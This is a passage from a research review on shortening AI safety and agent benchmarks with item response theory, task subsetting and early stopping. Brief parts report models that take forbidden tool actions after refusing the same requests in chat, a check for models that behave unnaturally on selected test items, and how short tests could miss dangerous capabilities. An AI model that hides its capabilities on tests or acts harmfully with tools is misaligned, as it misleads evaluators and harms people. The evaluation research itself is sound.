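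HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard are much more clearly opposed, which makes a single safety score misleading. A model that refuses everything is useless, yet it scores 100% on HarmBench, 100% on SORRY-Bench and 0% on OR-Bench-Hard, an average of 67%. A model that refuses only half of the harmful requests and answers all of the harmless ones is dangerous, but its scores of 50%, 50% and 100% also average 67%. Because two of the three benchmarks reward refusal, a developer could also raise the average by making the model refuse more requests of every kind.

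Such an average is also hard to recover from a short test. With 25 adaptively chosen items, the rank correlation with the full average of these three benchmarks was 0.79. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score, so that a higher score meant a stricter model on all three, raised the correlation to 0.96. But the reversed average measures only strictness, so a model that refuses everything gets the highest possible score. A developer who wants to know whether a model is both safe and useful has to report safety and usefulness separately.

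For the average of all eight benchmarks, the same reversal raised the rank correlation of 25 random items from 0.65 to 0.82, a larger gain than any method of choosing items produced. Combining the benchmarks in one short test also leaves fewer items for each ability. Spreading the same number of items over all the benchmarks, instead of using a separate truthfulness test, lowered recovery of the TruthfulQA ranking from 0.73 to 0.60.

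### What 25 items and ten items recover

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the short forms by calibrating on 75% of the models and predicting the full scores of the other 25%, over 20 random splits. They compared the chosen items with random sets of the same size and applied the same statistical correction to both, so any difference comes from the choice of items. The table gives the results for three fixed 25-item tests, one for each ability. The error is the root mean squared error, a typical distance between the predicted and the full result.

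| Ability | Error, chosen items | Error, random items | Rank correlation, chosen | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The three tests together use 75 items, under 2% of the suite. Choosing the items helped considerably with truthfulness but hardly at all with contextual harm. The errors are most likely on a 0-to-1 scale, which makes them 4 to 7 percentage points. The researchers' blog post, also titled *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, describes them as about 5% of a standard deviation, but errors that small would give rank correlations very close to 1.

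Adaptive tests needed even fewer items. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, about ten items recovered the rankings with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.94, using 97–99% fewer items than each full benchmark. The error in the predicted score was 18–34% lower than with ten random items. This reduction fell to 4–21% with 25 items, and with 50, random selection matched or beat adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks. The advantage lasted longer for the average of all eight, with OR-Bench-Hard reversed, where random selection needed about 55 items to match the error of 25 adaptive ones.

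For a single benchmark, then, an evaluator who can run 50 prompts may as well draw them at random and skip calibration. Using 50 of OR-Bench-Hard's 1,318 prompts still shortens the test by 96%. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Its method, which stays close to random selection, did best when only a few earlier models were available for calibration, and performed about as well as the strongest alternatives when hundreds or thousands were available.

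The fitted IRT model also gives a probability for each pattern of answers, so a model that fails easy items while passing hard ones stands out. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models, this check caught at least 90% of runs in which a model behaved unnaturally on selected items, but only 35% of runs in which it did so throughout the test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried the check only on models prompted to behave this way, and a model trained to deceive might be harder to catch.

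### Savings that vary by benchmark

Two months earlier, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) had applied Fluid Benchmarking to six safety benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. They held out ten models at a time and looked for the number of items the short test needed for its ranking of those ten to correlate with the full benchmark's ranking at 0.90 or better. This is a modest standard, since a test that swapped the first model with the second, the third with the fourth and so on through all ten would still have a correlation of 0.94.

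| Benchmark | Models | Full size | Adaptive items used | Rank correlation, adaptive | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP-Bio | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

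The savings range from 80% on SimpleSafetyTests to 99.9% on AIR-Bench, a set of adversarial prompts covering 314 categories of risk. An earlier abstract by Spagliardi and colleagues put the AIR-Bench figure at 99.7%. Most of the AIR-Bench saving doesn't depend on adaptive selection, because the benchmark is so repetitive that almost any small sample works. With 38 items, the adaptive test reached 0.94 and a random one 0.93, so random selection alone would save 99.3%. Spagliardi and colleagues explain that AIR-Bench has few highly discriminating items. An adaptive test soon uses them up, and a larger random sample is likely to include some of them.

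On SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions in seven categories, the adaptive test had not reached 0.90 after 3,000 items, when the researchers stopped it. Choosing items at random reached 0.90 with about 556. Poor calibration is a likely cause, since only 19 models were left for estimating the difficulty and discrimination of more than 11,000 items. The selection rule may also have drawn from too narrow a range of items, since a fixed subset of 3,000 items spread evenly over four bands of difficulty reached 0.91.

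The two studies disagree about HarmBench, where Spagliardi and colleagues found no benefit from choosing items adaptively. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calibrated on about twice as many models, which should have given them better estimates. They also measured the error in the score, while Spagliardi and colleagues compared only rankings. They used 296 items, probably because they left out HarmBench's 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

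How much discrimination varies among a benchmark's items is a weak guide to whether adaptive choice is worth the trouble. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest checking this variation in advance, since an adaptive test gains by finding the best items. But in their own results, discrimination varied most on WMDP-Bio, where adaptive choice gained 0.04 over random choice, and least on SimpleSafetyTests, where it gained 0.16.

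### Validity inherited from the full benchmark

All these figures describe how closely a short test matches the full benchmark. If the full benchmark measures the wrong thing, an accurate short version will too. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined the public leaderboard HELM Safety, from which Spagliardi and colleagues took four of their six benchmarks. On three of the leaderboard's four sets of harmful requests, the models passed 92–94% of items on average, which left little to distinguish them. Only the fourth, HarmBench, separated the models well enough to analyse.

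Stewart and colleagues tested whether a single tendency to refuse could explain the HarmBench results of 81 models. They hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them. A statistical model with three separate abilities, for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario and copyright requests, predicted the hidden results clearly better than the best statistical model with one ability. The copyright ability differed most from the other two, probably because reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether a model has memorised it. Two abilities still did somewhat better than one after the researchers removed the copyright items.

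They also found 13 items on which OpenAI and Anthropic models of equal overall ability behaved differently. These items matter little in the full 400-item benchmark, but two or three of them in a ten-item test could skew a comparison between the two companies' models.

A more basic limitation for agentic safety is that every prompt in both studies asks for a single reply. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in conversation also refuse them when given tools. It used 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, each in a plain version and in versions that offered the model tools, for example to transfer money or change a student's grade. A program checked the tool calls for 20 forbidden actions.

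Of the requests a model had refused in conversation, between 10% and 52%, depending on the model, led to a forbidden action when it had tools and an ordinary prompt. Access to tools may not account for the whole gap, because the tool prompts were also worded differently and named specific tools. Refusal rates in conversation poorly predicted even which of the five models acted more safely with tools, with a rank correlation of −0.1. Qwen3-14B had the second-highest refusal rate in conversation, 75%, and by far the highest rate of forbidden actions, 54%. Command R 7B refused less often, at 67%, and had the lowest rate of forbidden actions, 11%, partly because it seldom used tools at all. Five small or mid-sized open models can't show that this pattern holds generally, but *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) had already found the same gap between refusals in conversation and behavior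 with tools. It also cites a browser agent built on GPT-4o that pursued 98 of 100 harmful tasks under rewritten prompts, although the model refused the same requests in conversation.

### Short safety tests during training

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues propose using short tests to monitor individual checkpoints, but neither they nor Spagliardi and colleagues tested any checkpoints. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, also give checkpoints as their leading example, but they test their method, which is for question benchmarks, only on models from public leaderboards.

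The proposal makes little sense for refusal tests during pre-training. A base model has not learned to refuse and would probably fail nearly every item, so we would learn almost nothing from its answers. A judge might even rate a very early checkpoint as safe because its gibberish contains no usable help. The calibration doesn't suit base models either, since all 192 models used for it were finished chat models.

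Questions about dangerous knowledge are more promising. WMDP-Bio contains multiple-choice questions on biology that could help someone make a bioweapon. A base model can answer them, and it acquires much of the relevant knowledge in pre-training. Spagliardi and colleagues count a wrong answer as the safe one, so a checkpoint without this knowledge would score well, and a falling score would be a sign that the model is acquiring it. An evaluator would still have to recalibrate the items on base models, as Hofmann and colleagues did for their benchmarks.

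Checkpoints from post-training resemble the calibration models much more closely, but neighbouring ones are hard to tell apart. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that 40-item tests could separate 99.5% of all pairs of models on at least one benchmark. Of the 41 pairs the tests could not separate, 24 were snapshots or size variants from the same company, the closest match in the data to two checkpoints of one run. The two models in each of these 41 pairs typically got different marks on about 1,050 items. Some of this is noise, since a model asked the same TruthfulQA questions again typically changed its result on a quarter of them. Even so, a model's handling of hundreds of prompts could change without a developer seeing a change in any of the ability scores.

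Shortening these tests also saves little money. Spagliardi and colleagues spent about $100, or about $3.45 per model, to put all 12,708 questions in SafetyBench and WMDP-Bio to 29 models. At that rate, testing all 753 checkpoints of OLMo 2-32B in full would cost about $2,600, compared with roughly $600,000 for agent benchmarks. Prompts that need a longer answer and a judge cost more than multiple-choice questions, but a developer who can afford to train a large model can usually afford to ask all of them. Shortening a test saves far more money when the items are agentic tasks, which Spagliardi and colleagues leave to future work.

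## Running fewer tasks on agent benchmarks

Shortening a test saves the most money when its tasks are agentic, but agent benchmarks have few tasks to drop. The eight that Ndzomga studied have 45 to 307 tasks each. Tasks in the same benchmark are also poor substitutes for one another. For every pair of tasks in a benchmark, Ndzomga measured the correlation between success on one and success on the other across agents. The average was 0.30 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and 0.03 on Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark.

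Past results are scarce too. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had answers from 192 chat models, but seven of Ndzomga's eight benchmarks had results for only 13 to 38 agents. A model may also fail a task with one scaffold and pass it with another, so tasks chosen using results from older scaffolds may not suit agents that use a new one.

### Keeping the tasks that 30–70% of agents solved

Ndzomga proposes running new agents only on the tasks that 30–70% of past agents solved. These tasks are chosen for their item information, described earlier, which peaks when an agent has an even chance of passing. Item information falls to half its maximum only at pass rates of about 15% and 85%, so a wider band would also be defensible. Ndzomga chose the narrower one to cut the number of tasks by about half.

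The data cover eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. Seven of the benchmarks come from Kapoor and Stroebl's leaderboard, and the eighth is Terminal-Bench 2.0. The table compares the subsets chosen by the rule with random subsets of the same size. It shows the correlation between how agents rank on each subset and how they rank on the full benchmark, averaged over several kinds of trial described below.

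| Benchmark | Agents | Tasks | Tasks kept | Rank correlation, 30–70% rule | Rank correlation, random (average) | Rank correlation, random (worst draw) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 101 | 89 | 39 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| GAIA | 32 | 165 | 82 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| SWE-bench Verified (short version) | 28 | 50 | 21 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| USACO | 13 | 307 | 93 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
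| TAU-bench Airline | 26 | 50 | 28 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| CoreBench Hard | 38 | 45 | 15 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Online Mind2Web | 22 | 300 | 95 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| SciCode | 24 | 65 | 4 | 0.74 | 0.36 | −0.19 |

SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, is the exception. Only four of its 65 tasks fall in the band, too few for a stable ranking, so Ndzomga leaves it out of the main results. For such cases, Ndzomga advises widening the band to 25–75% and then to 15–85% if fewer than 10% of tasks qualify.

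On the other seven benchmarks, the rule removes 44–70% of the tasks. Most of its advantage over random selection comes from TAU-bench Airline, CoreBench Hard and Online Mind2Web. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has by far the most agents, a random subset does equally well on average. A better reason to use the rule is that an evaluator draws a random subset only once, and a single draw can do worse than the average.

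Ndzomga estimates that the rule saves about $447 of the roughly $720 cost per agent on the six benchmarks with known prices. The estimate assumes that every task costs the same, which is too optimistic on at least some benchmarks. Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, ordered the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified by how close their pass rates were to 50%. The half closest to 50% cost $133 to run, or 59% of the $225 for the full set. Agents solve most of this benchmark, so its mid-range tasks are harder than average, and agents tend to spend more on harder tasks.

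The rule also requires running five to ten agents on the full benchmark first, and closer to fifteen before the selection is stable. After that, Ndzomga recommends running the full benchmark occasionally and selecting new tasks if the rank correlation drops below 0.75. A sudden jump in capability can make the chosen tasks too easy much sooner than gradual progress would.

### Stable rankings and unstable scores

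To find out how well a short test works on agents it has not seen, Ndzomga hid some agents, chose the tasks from the results of the others, and then predicted the hidden agents' full scores and ranks. There were five versions of this trial:

- Same scaffold: hide one agent at a time, and use only other agents with the same scaffold.
- Any scaffold: hide one agent at a time, and use all the others.
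- Random split: hide a random 20% of the agents, and repeat this 100 times.
- New scaffold: hide every agent that uses a particular scaffold.
- Time order: predict each agent from those submitted before it, as a real leaderboard would have to.

Ndzomga tried six ways of choosing tasks: the 30–70% rule, random selection, taking the hardest tasks, taking the easiest tasks, taking an even spread of difficulties, and a greedy method that kept adding whichever task most improved the predicted scores. The "best" columns below use whichever method did best on each benchmark, and the "average" columns use all six.

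| Trial | Rank correlation, best | Rank correlation, average | R², best | R², average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same scaffold | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Any scaffold | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Random split | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| New scaffold | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Time order | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.52 |

With the best methods, the rank correlation stays between 0.90 and 0.96, but R² falls from 0.90 to 0.65 with a new scaffold and to 0.54 with random splits. On Online Mind2Web, R² was negative with a new scaffold even though the rank correlation was above 0.90. The figures for the best methods are optimistic because an evaluator can't know in advance which method will do best on a given benchmark, but the averages show the same pattern.

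Random splits gave the lowest R², which is odd because agents hidden at random should resemble the remaining ones more closely than agents with a new scaffold do. A likely cause is that the hidden groups are small. On seven of the benchmarks, a fifth of the agents is only three to eight agents. If their scores happen to be similar, the denominator of R² is tiny, and even modest errors produce a low value. The drop in R² with a new scaffold is therefore better evidence that score predictions actually become unreliable.

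Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, offer a model that would explain why rankings survive a change of scaffold. They split an agent's ability into one part for the model, θₘ, and one for the scaffold, θₛ. The chance of solving a task of difficulty b is then

P = σ(θₘ + θₛ − b)

Suppose a strong model has ability 1, a weak one has ability 0, and the task has difficulty 1.5. With a scaffold of ability 0.5, the strong model solves the task 50% of the time and the weak one 27%. With a better scaffold of ability 1.5, they solve it 73% and 50% of the time. Both scores rise by about 23 percentage points, but the strong model still ranks first, as it would under this formula with any scaffold that both models used.

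The formula fits existing results well. Ge and colleagues held out agents whose model and scaffold each appeared elsewhere in the data, but not together, and predicted which tasks they would solve. On SWE-bench Verified, a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure 93% of the time. The figure was 85% when using only each task's average pass rate, and 95% for an IRT model that had seen all the results. Results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 were similar.

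However, Ge and colleagues warn that the two parts may stop being independent as developers train models for particular scaffolds. A model could then do much better with its own scaffold than with another, and the order could change. Their method also can't predict the ability of a new model or scaffold, and most safety evaluations are of new models.

### Danger thresholds and the hardest tasks

A danger threshold is an absolute level, so a ranking can't show whether a model has crossed it. Ndzomga accepts that the 30–70% rule is unsuitable for claims about absolute capability.

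Ndzomga also argues that absolute scores are misleading even when an evaluator runs every task. He cites research that found serious faults in seven of ten widely used agent benchmarks, where an agent could pass without having the skill or get credit for a wrong answer. These faults are a good reason for leaderboards to publish only rankings, but a decision about safeguards depends on what the model can do, so the better response there is to fix the benchmarks.

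A second problem for safety is that the rule discards the tasks no agent has solved yet. Suppose a benchmark has 100 hacking tasks. Nearly all earlier agents solve 40 of them, about half solve another 30, and none has solved the last 30. A new model matches the best earlier one on the first 70 tasks and also solves six of the last 30. Its score is six points higher on the full benchmark but unchanged on the middle 30, so a test that used only those 30 would miss what may be the first sign of a dangerous skill.

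In Ndzomga's trials, the hardest tasks were by far the worst basis for a short test, with an average rank correlation of 0.64 and an R² of −3.36. This fits their low item information. But item information is an average over the possible results. An evaluator learns almost nothing from an expected failure on a task that no agent has solved, while a single pass would be important.

An evaluator could therefore run the hardest tasks as a separate set. In the example, this means running 60 tasks instead of 30, so the cut in tasks falls from 70% to 40%. The saving in money shrinks even more, because hard tasks tend to cost more. A new benchmark has no past results to show which tasks are hard, but a language model can make a useful guess from the task descriptions. Asgari and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 rate the tasks of ten agent benchmarks for about $45 in total. On SWE-bench Verified, agents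 typically failed 53 of the 100 tasks rated hardest, compared with 27 of 100 random tasks. Running the 100 tasks rated hardest cost $80, and the random 100 cost $45.

None of Ndzomga's eight benchmarks tests safety, and none of the agents used a pre-training checkpoint. A benchmark of dangerous skills that few agents have yet acquired would probably resemble SciCode, with hardly any tasks in the band. The same would be true of almost any agent benchmark for an early checkpoint.

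### Estimating the score from fewer tasks

Random sampling sets the standard that any cleverer way of estimating a score has to beat. It needs no past results, and its errors average out to zero over many draws. If an agent's full score is p and the evaluator runs n of the N tasks, the average size of the error is about

0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n) × √(1 − n/N)

The middle part is the usual standard error, the 0.8 converts it to an average distance, and the last part accounts for how much of the benchmark the sample covers. For 100 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and an agent that solves 73% of them, the formula gives 3.2 percentage points, close to the 3.3 that Asgari and colleagues measured.

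Asgari and colleagues also tried using the mid-range tasks to estimate an agent's full score, with bad results. The median error was 12.6 points on SWE-bench Verified and 31.1 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents fail about three quarters of the tasks. A typical agent will score about 50% on tasks that half of all agents solve, whatever its full score is. Ndzomga corrects for this with a formula fitted to past results, whereas Asgari and colleagues used the raw percentage.

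They mainly studied how to choose tasks without using any past results, which they call black-box test selection. They compared fourteen strategies, including random sampling, using published results for 12 to 101 agents on each of ten benchmarks. Category partition, a method from conventional software testing, estimated scores best. It sorts tasks into categories by features such as which project the code belongs to, how long the description is, and whether it contains an error message. It then takes one task from each category in turn until the budget runs out.

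For one agent, which used DeepSeek V3.2, category partition chose 60 of the 296 tasks in SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of software faults in several programming languages. This reduced the cost from $114 to $20, and the estimated score was off by 0.8 points. The median error over 13 agents on the same benchmark was larger, at 3.3 points, compared with 4.2 for random sampling.

Category partition had the lowest median error on five of the ten benchmarks. But its advantage is less certain than the statistical tests suggest, because all the agents on a benchmark ran the same selected tasks. A lucky or unlucky selection therefore changes the error for all of them at once, while the figures for random sampling are averages over 100 draws. On USACO, a competitive programming benchmark, category partition was off by 13.8 points and random sampling by 4.2.

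Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation*, use much more information about past runs. They argue that a pass or fail result wastes most of what a trajectory contains, such as which files the agent read and what it tried to change. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model summarises each past trajectory under four headings: the goal, the context the agent explored, its edits, and its overall path.
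2. An IRT model uses these summaries, together with the pass and fail results, to estimate how informative each task is. The evaluator sorts the tasks into groups by past pass rate and takes the most informative ones from every group.
3. A new agent runs only the chosen tasks. The IRT model estimates its ability from the results and predicts its score on the full benchmark.

The tests covered four versions of SWE-bench, with 14 to 70 models each. With 10% of the tasks, the average error was 4.1 points and the rank correlation was 0.97. The summaries seem to help, since the error rose to 5.4 points when they were left out of the selection step.

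Seven other IRT-based methods had average errors of 12.6 to 28.7 points, far worse than random sampling should do. Duan and colleagues left random sampling out of their main comparison, but by the formula above, a random 10% of tasks would be off by about 4.8 points on average across the four benchmarks, even in the worst case, where an agent solves half the tasks. The new method had much lower errors than the other seven and probably beats random sampling on three of the benchmarks. On the full SWE-bench, however, its error was 4.8 points, compared with at most 2.5 for a random sample of 229 tasks. That benchmark had results for only 14 models, which is very little data for fitting such a complicated statistical model.

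Predicting a task's difficulty from its content could reduce the need for past runs. On SWE-bench Verified, Ge and colleagues' predictions for new tasks ranked a random success above a random failure 79% of the time when they used only the task description, and 84% of the time when they also used the code, the tests and the correct solution. The extra material made almost no difference on Terminal-Bench 2.0. For an entirely new benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, the best figure was 70%, so an evaluator with a new set of dangerous tasks would get only a rough idea of their difficulty.

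### Testing successive versions of one agent

Agents on a leaderboard are easier to rank than neighbouring checkpoints, because leaderboards mix weak agents with strong ones. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) provides the closest evidence for neighbouring checkpoints. It studies an agent that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of users a month. The agent's developers test it again whenever they change the model, prompts or tools. The benchmark has 519 questions, and a full run takes about three hours.

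She and Lin collected 574 past runs over 52 days. They used the 287 from the first four weeks for calibration and the other 287 to test several shortcuts. To build the fixed subset in the table below, they sorted the questions by difficulty, divided them into equal groups, and took the middle question from each. The adaptive test used an IRT model with a single ability. The table shows average errors in percentage points.

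| Questions run | Random sample | Fixed subset | Adaptive, one ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.41 | 3.28 | 6.46 |
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 2.92 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.37 |
| 300 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.79 |

Ranking was harder than on the leaderboards but still worked fairly well. With 100 questions, the fixed subset put 88.5% of pairs of runs in the right order, compared with 87.6% for random sampling. Neither method is accurate enough for a developer who wants to know whether one particular change made the agent slightly worse.

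They also tried caching, which means reusing old results for questions whose results have hardly changed over the past week. Caching preserved rankings about as well as random sampling at similar cost, but it estimated scores badly. When it ran 69% of the questions, its error was 1.54 points, compared with 0.93 for random sampling with slightly fewer questions. One likely reason is that the reused results miss any improvement on the skipped questions. Caching would be a particularly bad way to save money on safety tests, because dangerous tasks that the agent has always failed would be among the first skipped.

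### Adaptive choice or a fixed subset

The studies disagree about whether adapting the tasks to each agent is worthwhile. Ge and colleagues found that it helps when each agent attempts very few tasks. They simulated adaptive tests of 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified, starting from the ability their formula predicted for each combination of model and scaffold. Before any tasks were attempted, this estimate was as accurate as one from about ten random tasks. By about 40 tasks, the advantage had disappeared. They compared adaptive choice only with random choice, so their results don't show whether a good fixed subset would have done equally well.

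She and Lin did compare adaptive testing with a fixed subset, and the result depended on the budget and the IRT model. When the model had one ability, adaptive testing was less accurate than the fixed subset at 100 questions or fewer, and slightly more accurate from 200. When the model had several abilities, adaptive testing was clearly more accurate, with an error of 1.97 points at 100 questions and 1.03 at 200. Duan and colleagues instead found their fixed subset more accurate, with an average error of 4.1 points, compared with 15.0 for AutoJudger, which chooses tasks adaptively with the help of a language model. But AutoJudger's developers intended it for models that handle images as well as text, and it did worse here than random sampling should, so this result is weak evidence about adaptive testing in general.

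The studies probably disagree partly because they tried to estimate different things. An adaptive test that models a single ability concentrates on tasks near the agent's level. This measures ability efficiently, as Ge and colleagues wanted, but the evaluator then has to rely on the IRT model to predict results on all the easier and harder tasks. If the IRT model is slightly wrong, so is the score. A fixed subset has the same problem if it covers too narrow a range of difficulty. When Duan and colleagues took the most informative tasks without spreading them over different difficulties, their error rose from 4.1 to 17.6 points. Modelling several abilities improves the predictions, but She and Lin estimated those abilities from 287 earlier runs, and few safety evaluators have close to that many.

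She and Lin chose the fixed subset for everyday use, even though the best adaptive test was more accurate, because all its questions can run at the same time and developers can compare two versions question by question. The subset also needed little calibration. One built from 14 runs on a single day had an error of 1.41 points with 200 questions, almost the same as one built from four weeks of runs. It also worked on five other families of agents without adjustment, with an error of 1.47 points compared with 1.86 for random sampling.

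For safety tests, the better default seems to be a fixed subset that covers every level of difficulty, including tasks no agent has solved, so that every run includes hard tasks. She and Lin did not check whether their short tests would have led to the same release decisions as the full benchmark, so it is still unknown how close a model can be to a danger threshold before such a test can no longer be trusted.

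## optstop: ending repetition once an estimate is precise

Evaluators give a model several trials per item because a model that passes once may fail on its next attempt. They usually fix the number of trials before the run starts, so they keep running trials after the score is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) proposes deciding when to stop during the run. Its tool, optstop, is an open-source Python library from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It regularly recalculates how precise the estimated score is and ends the test once the precision reaches a set target. Unlike Fluid Benchmarking, it doesn't need a calibrated item bank, so evaluators can use it on a new set of dangerous tasks.

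### Narrow intervals and flat ones

The tool measures precision with a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability, given the results so far and the assumptions of a statistical model. For example, if the 97% credible interval for a success rate runs from 0.48 to 0.53, there is a 97% chance under those assumptions that the true rate lies in that range. By default, optstop's precision rule uses 97% intervals and stops repetition when the interval is narrower than 0.05, or about 2.5 percentage points either way.

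A simple formula shows roughly how many trials this takes. If every trial has the same chance p of success, a 97% interval reaches width w after about

n = 18.8 × p(1 − p) / w²

trials. (The 18.8 is 4 × 2.17², because a 97% interval extends 2.17 standard errors to each side.) For a width of 0.05, a model with a 50% pass rate needs about 1,900 trials and one with a 5% pass rate needs about 360. Middling scores cost the most because p(1 − p), the variance of a single result, is largest at 50%. Halving the width always takes four times as many trials.

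The rule can end the repetition of a single item or the test of a whole group of items, such as one model's attempts at one benchmark. In ordinary tests, nearly all the savings come from ending whole groups. By Pilditch's formula for single items, a model would have to pass an item nearly 60 times in a row before the interval for that item was narrower than 0.05, but evaluators rarely plan more than ten trials per item.

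A stabilisation rule covers intervals that are still wide but have almost stopped narrowing. The software fits a straight line to the last 15 interval widths and stops if the line is nearly flat. A flat line only means that further precision would take many more trials, because an interval always narrows more slowly as trials accumulate. *Optimal stopping*, AISI's blog post about the tool, overstates this by describing it as the point where "the data has nothing more to tell us".

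The default setting for "flat" is so strict that the rule hardly matters in practice. With a 50% pass rate and an update every ten trials, the formula above implies that the rule would trigger only after more than 10,000 trials. Pilditch tested the rule on simulated data with a setting 100 times looser, and all nine simulated tests stopped after about a fifth to a quarter of their trials, whether the target width was 0.05 or 0.005. An evaluator who loosens the setting this much could therefore get a far less precise estimate than requested.

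### Differences between items

The simple formula overestimates the number of trials needed because it treats all items as equally hard. Repetition only has to average out the variation between runs of the same item. If a model always passes half the items of a benchmark and always fails the other half, its pass rate is 50%, but running each item once gives its exact score on that benchmark.

To take this into account, optstop uses a hierarchical model, which estimates a success rate θᵢ for every item together with the distribution of these rates across the group:

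log(θᵢ / (1 − θᵢ)) = μ + s × zᵢ

Here μ is the typical level of the group, s is how much the items differ, and zᵢ is the position of item i on a standard bell curve. The statistical model pools information across items. For example, if the model being evaluated has passed an item in its only trial, the estimate for that item falls between the group's typical rate and 100%. The stopping rule uses the interval for the average of all the θᵢ.

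The p(1 − p) in the simple formula then becomes the average of θᵢ(1 − θᵢ) over the items, which is smaller whenever items differ in difficulty. In one of Pilditch's tests, a model with a 50% pass rate needed 815 trials instead of 1,900. These counts imply an average within-item variance of about 0.11, compared with 0.25 if every item had a 50% chance of being passed.

### Nine tests of 2,000 trials

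Pilditch ran nine tests, each with about 200 items and ten trials per item. He let every test finish and recorded when optstop would have stopped it, to compare the early estimate with the full result from the same run. Three tests used the pass-or-fail benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and MMLU. The other six used WritingBench, a set of writing tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5. He varied the writing's quality by limiting its length, and scored it either as a whole number from 0 to 10 or on a continuous scale.

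| Scoring | Test | Trials before stopping | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | MATH, GPT-3.5 Turbo (5% correct) | 318 | 84% |
| | GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o (50% correct) | 815 | 59% |
| | MMLU, GPT-4o (83% correct) | about 460 | 77% |
| Marks from 0 to 10 | WritingBench, at most 50 tokens | about 490 | 75% |
| | WritingBench, at most 500 tokens | 857 | 57% |
| | WritingBench, at most 5,000 tokens | 152 | 92% |
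| Continuous | WritingBench, at most 50 tokens | 54 | 97% |
| | WritingBench, at most 500 tokens | 142 | 93% |
| | WritingBench, at most 5,000 tokens | 100 | 95% |

(The two approximate figures follow from the average savings that Pilditch reports for each type of scoring.)

Eight of the nine tests ended because the interval was narrow enough. The exception was the WritingBench test with marks from 0 to 10 and a 500-token limit. When a test is scored in marks, optstop tries to identify the most common mark, but the marks in this test were too spread out for it to do so. A separate rule ended the test once the spread was known precisely enough. The stabilisation rule never triggered.

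On a scale from 0 to 1, the early estimates differed from the full results by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most. When Pilditch compared the early and full results item by item, six tests met his standard for equivalence and three were undecided: MATH, GPQA Diamond, and the marks test with the 5,000-token limit. Across all nine tests in a pooled analysis, the average effect of stopping early was 0.0003, and he takes this as resolving the undecided cases. The pooled result is good evidence that early stopping doesn't systematically raise or lower scores, but weaker evidence that any single test is accurate, since errors of +0.02 in one test and −0.02 in another would average zero.

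### Items the test never reaches

Optstop keeps every item eligible but can stop before running them all. Four of the nine tests stopped during their first pass through the items, the shortest after covering only 54 of 200, although the abstract of *Knowing When to Stop* on the ICML website mentions "full benchmark coverage".

The items therefore have to be in random order. If a benchmark lists its items from easy to hard, a test could stop after only the easy ones and produce a precise but badly inflated score. Inspect, AISI's software for running evaluations, can shuffle the items but doesn't by default.

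Pilditch's tests ran in a fixed order, which may explain the largest error, an early estimate that was off by 0.022 in the continuous test with the 5,000-token limit. On the 100 items that this test had reached, the early and full scores differed by only 0.003, so most of the error came from the items it had not reached. When Pilditch replayed the pass-or-fail and continuous tests in 15 random orders each, the estimates typically varied by less than 0.006, which suggests that the original order affected the estimate.

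In a safety test, a skipped item could be the one dangerous task the model can do. Evaluators can reduce this risk by dividing the items into groups, because optstop applies its rules to each group separately. Pilditch recommends a group for each combination of factors that might affect performance, such as task and difficulty. Tasks that no earlier model has solved could form their own group, so that precise results on easier tasks wouldn't end the testing of the hard ones. More groups mean more trials, since each group must reach the target width on its own.

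### Checking the interval again and again

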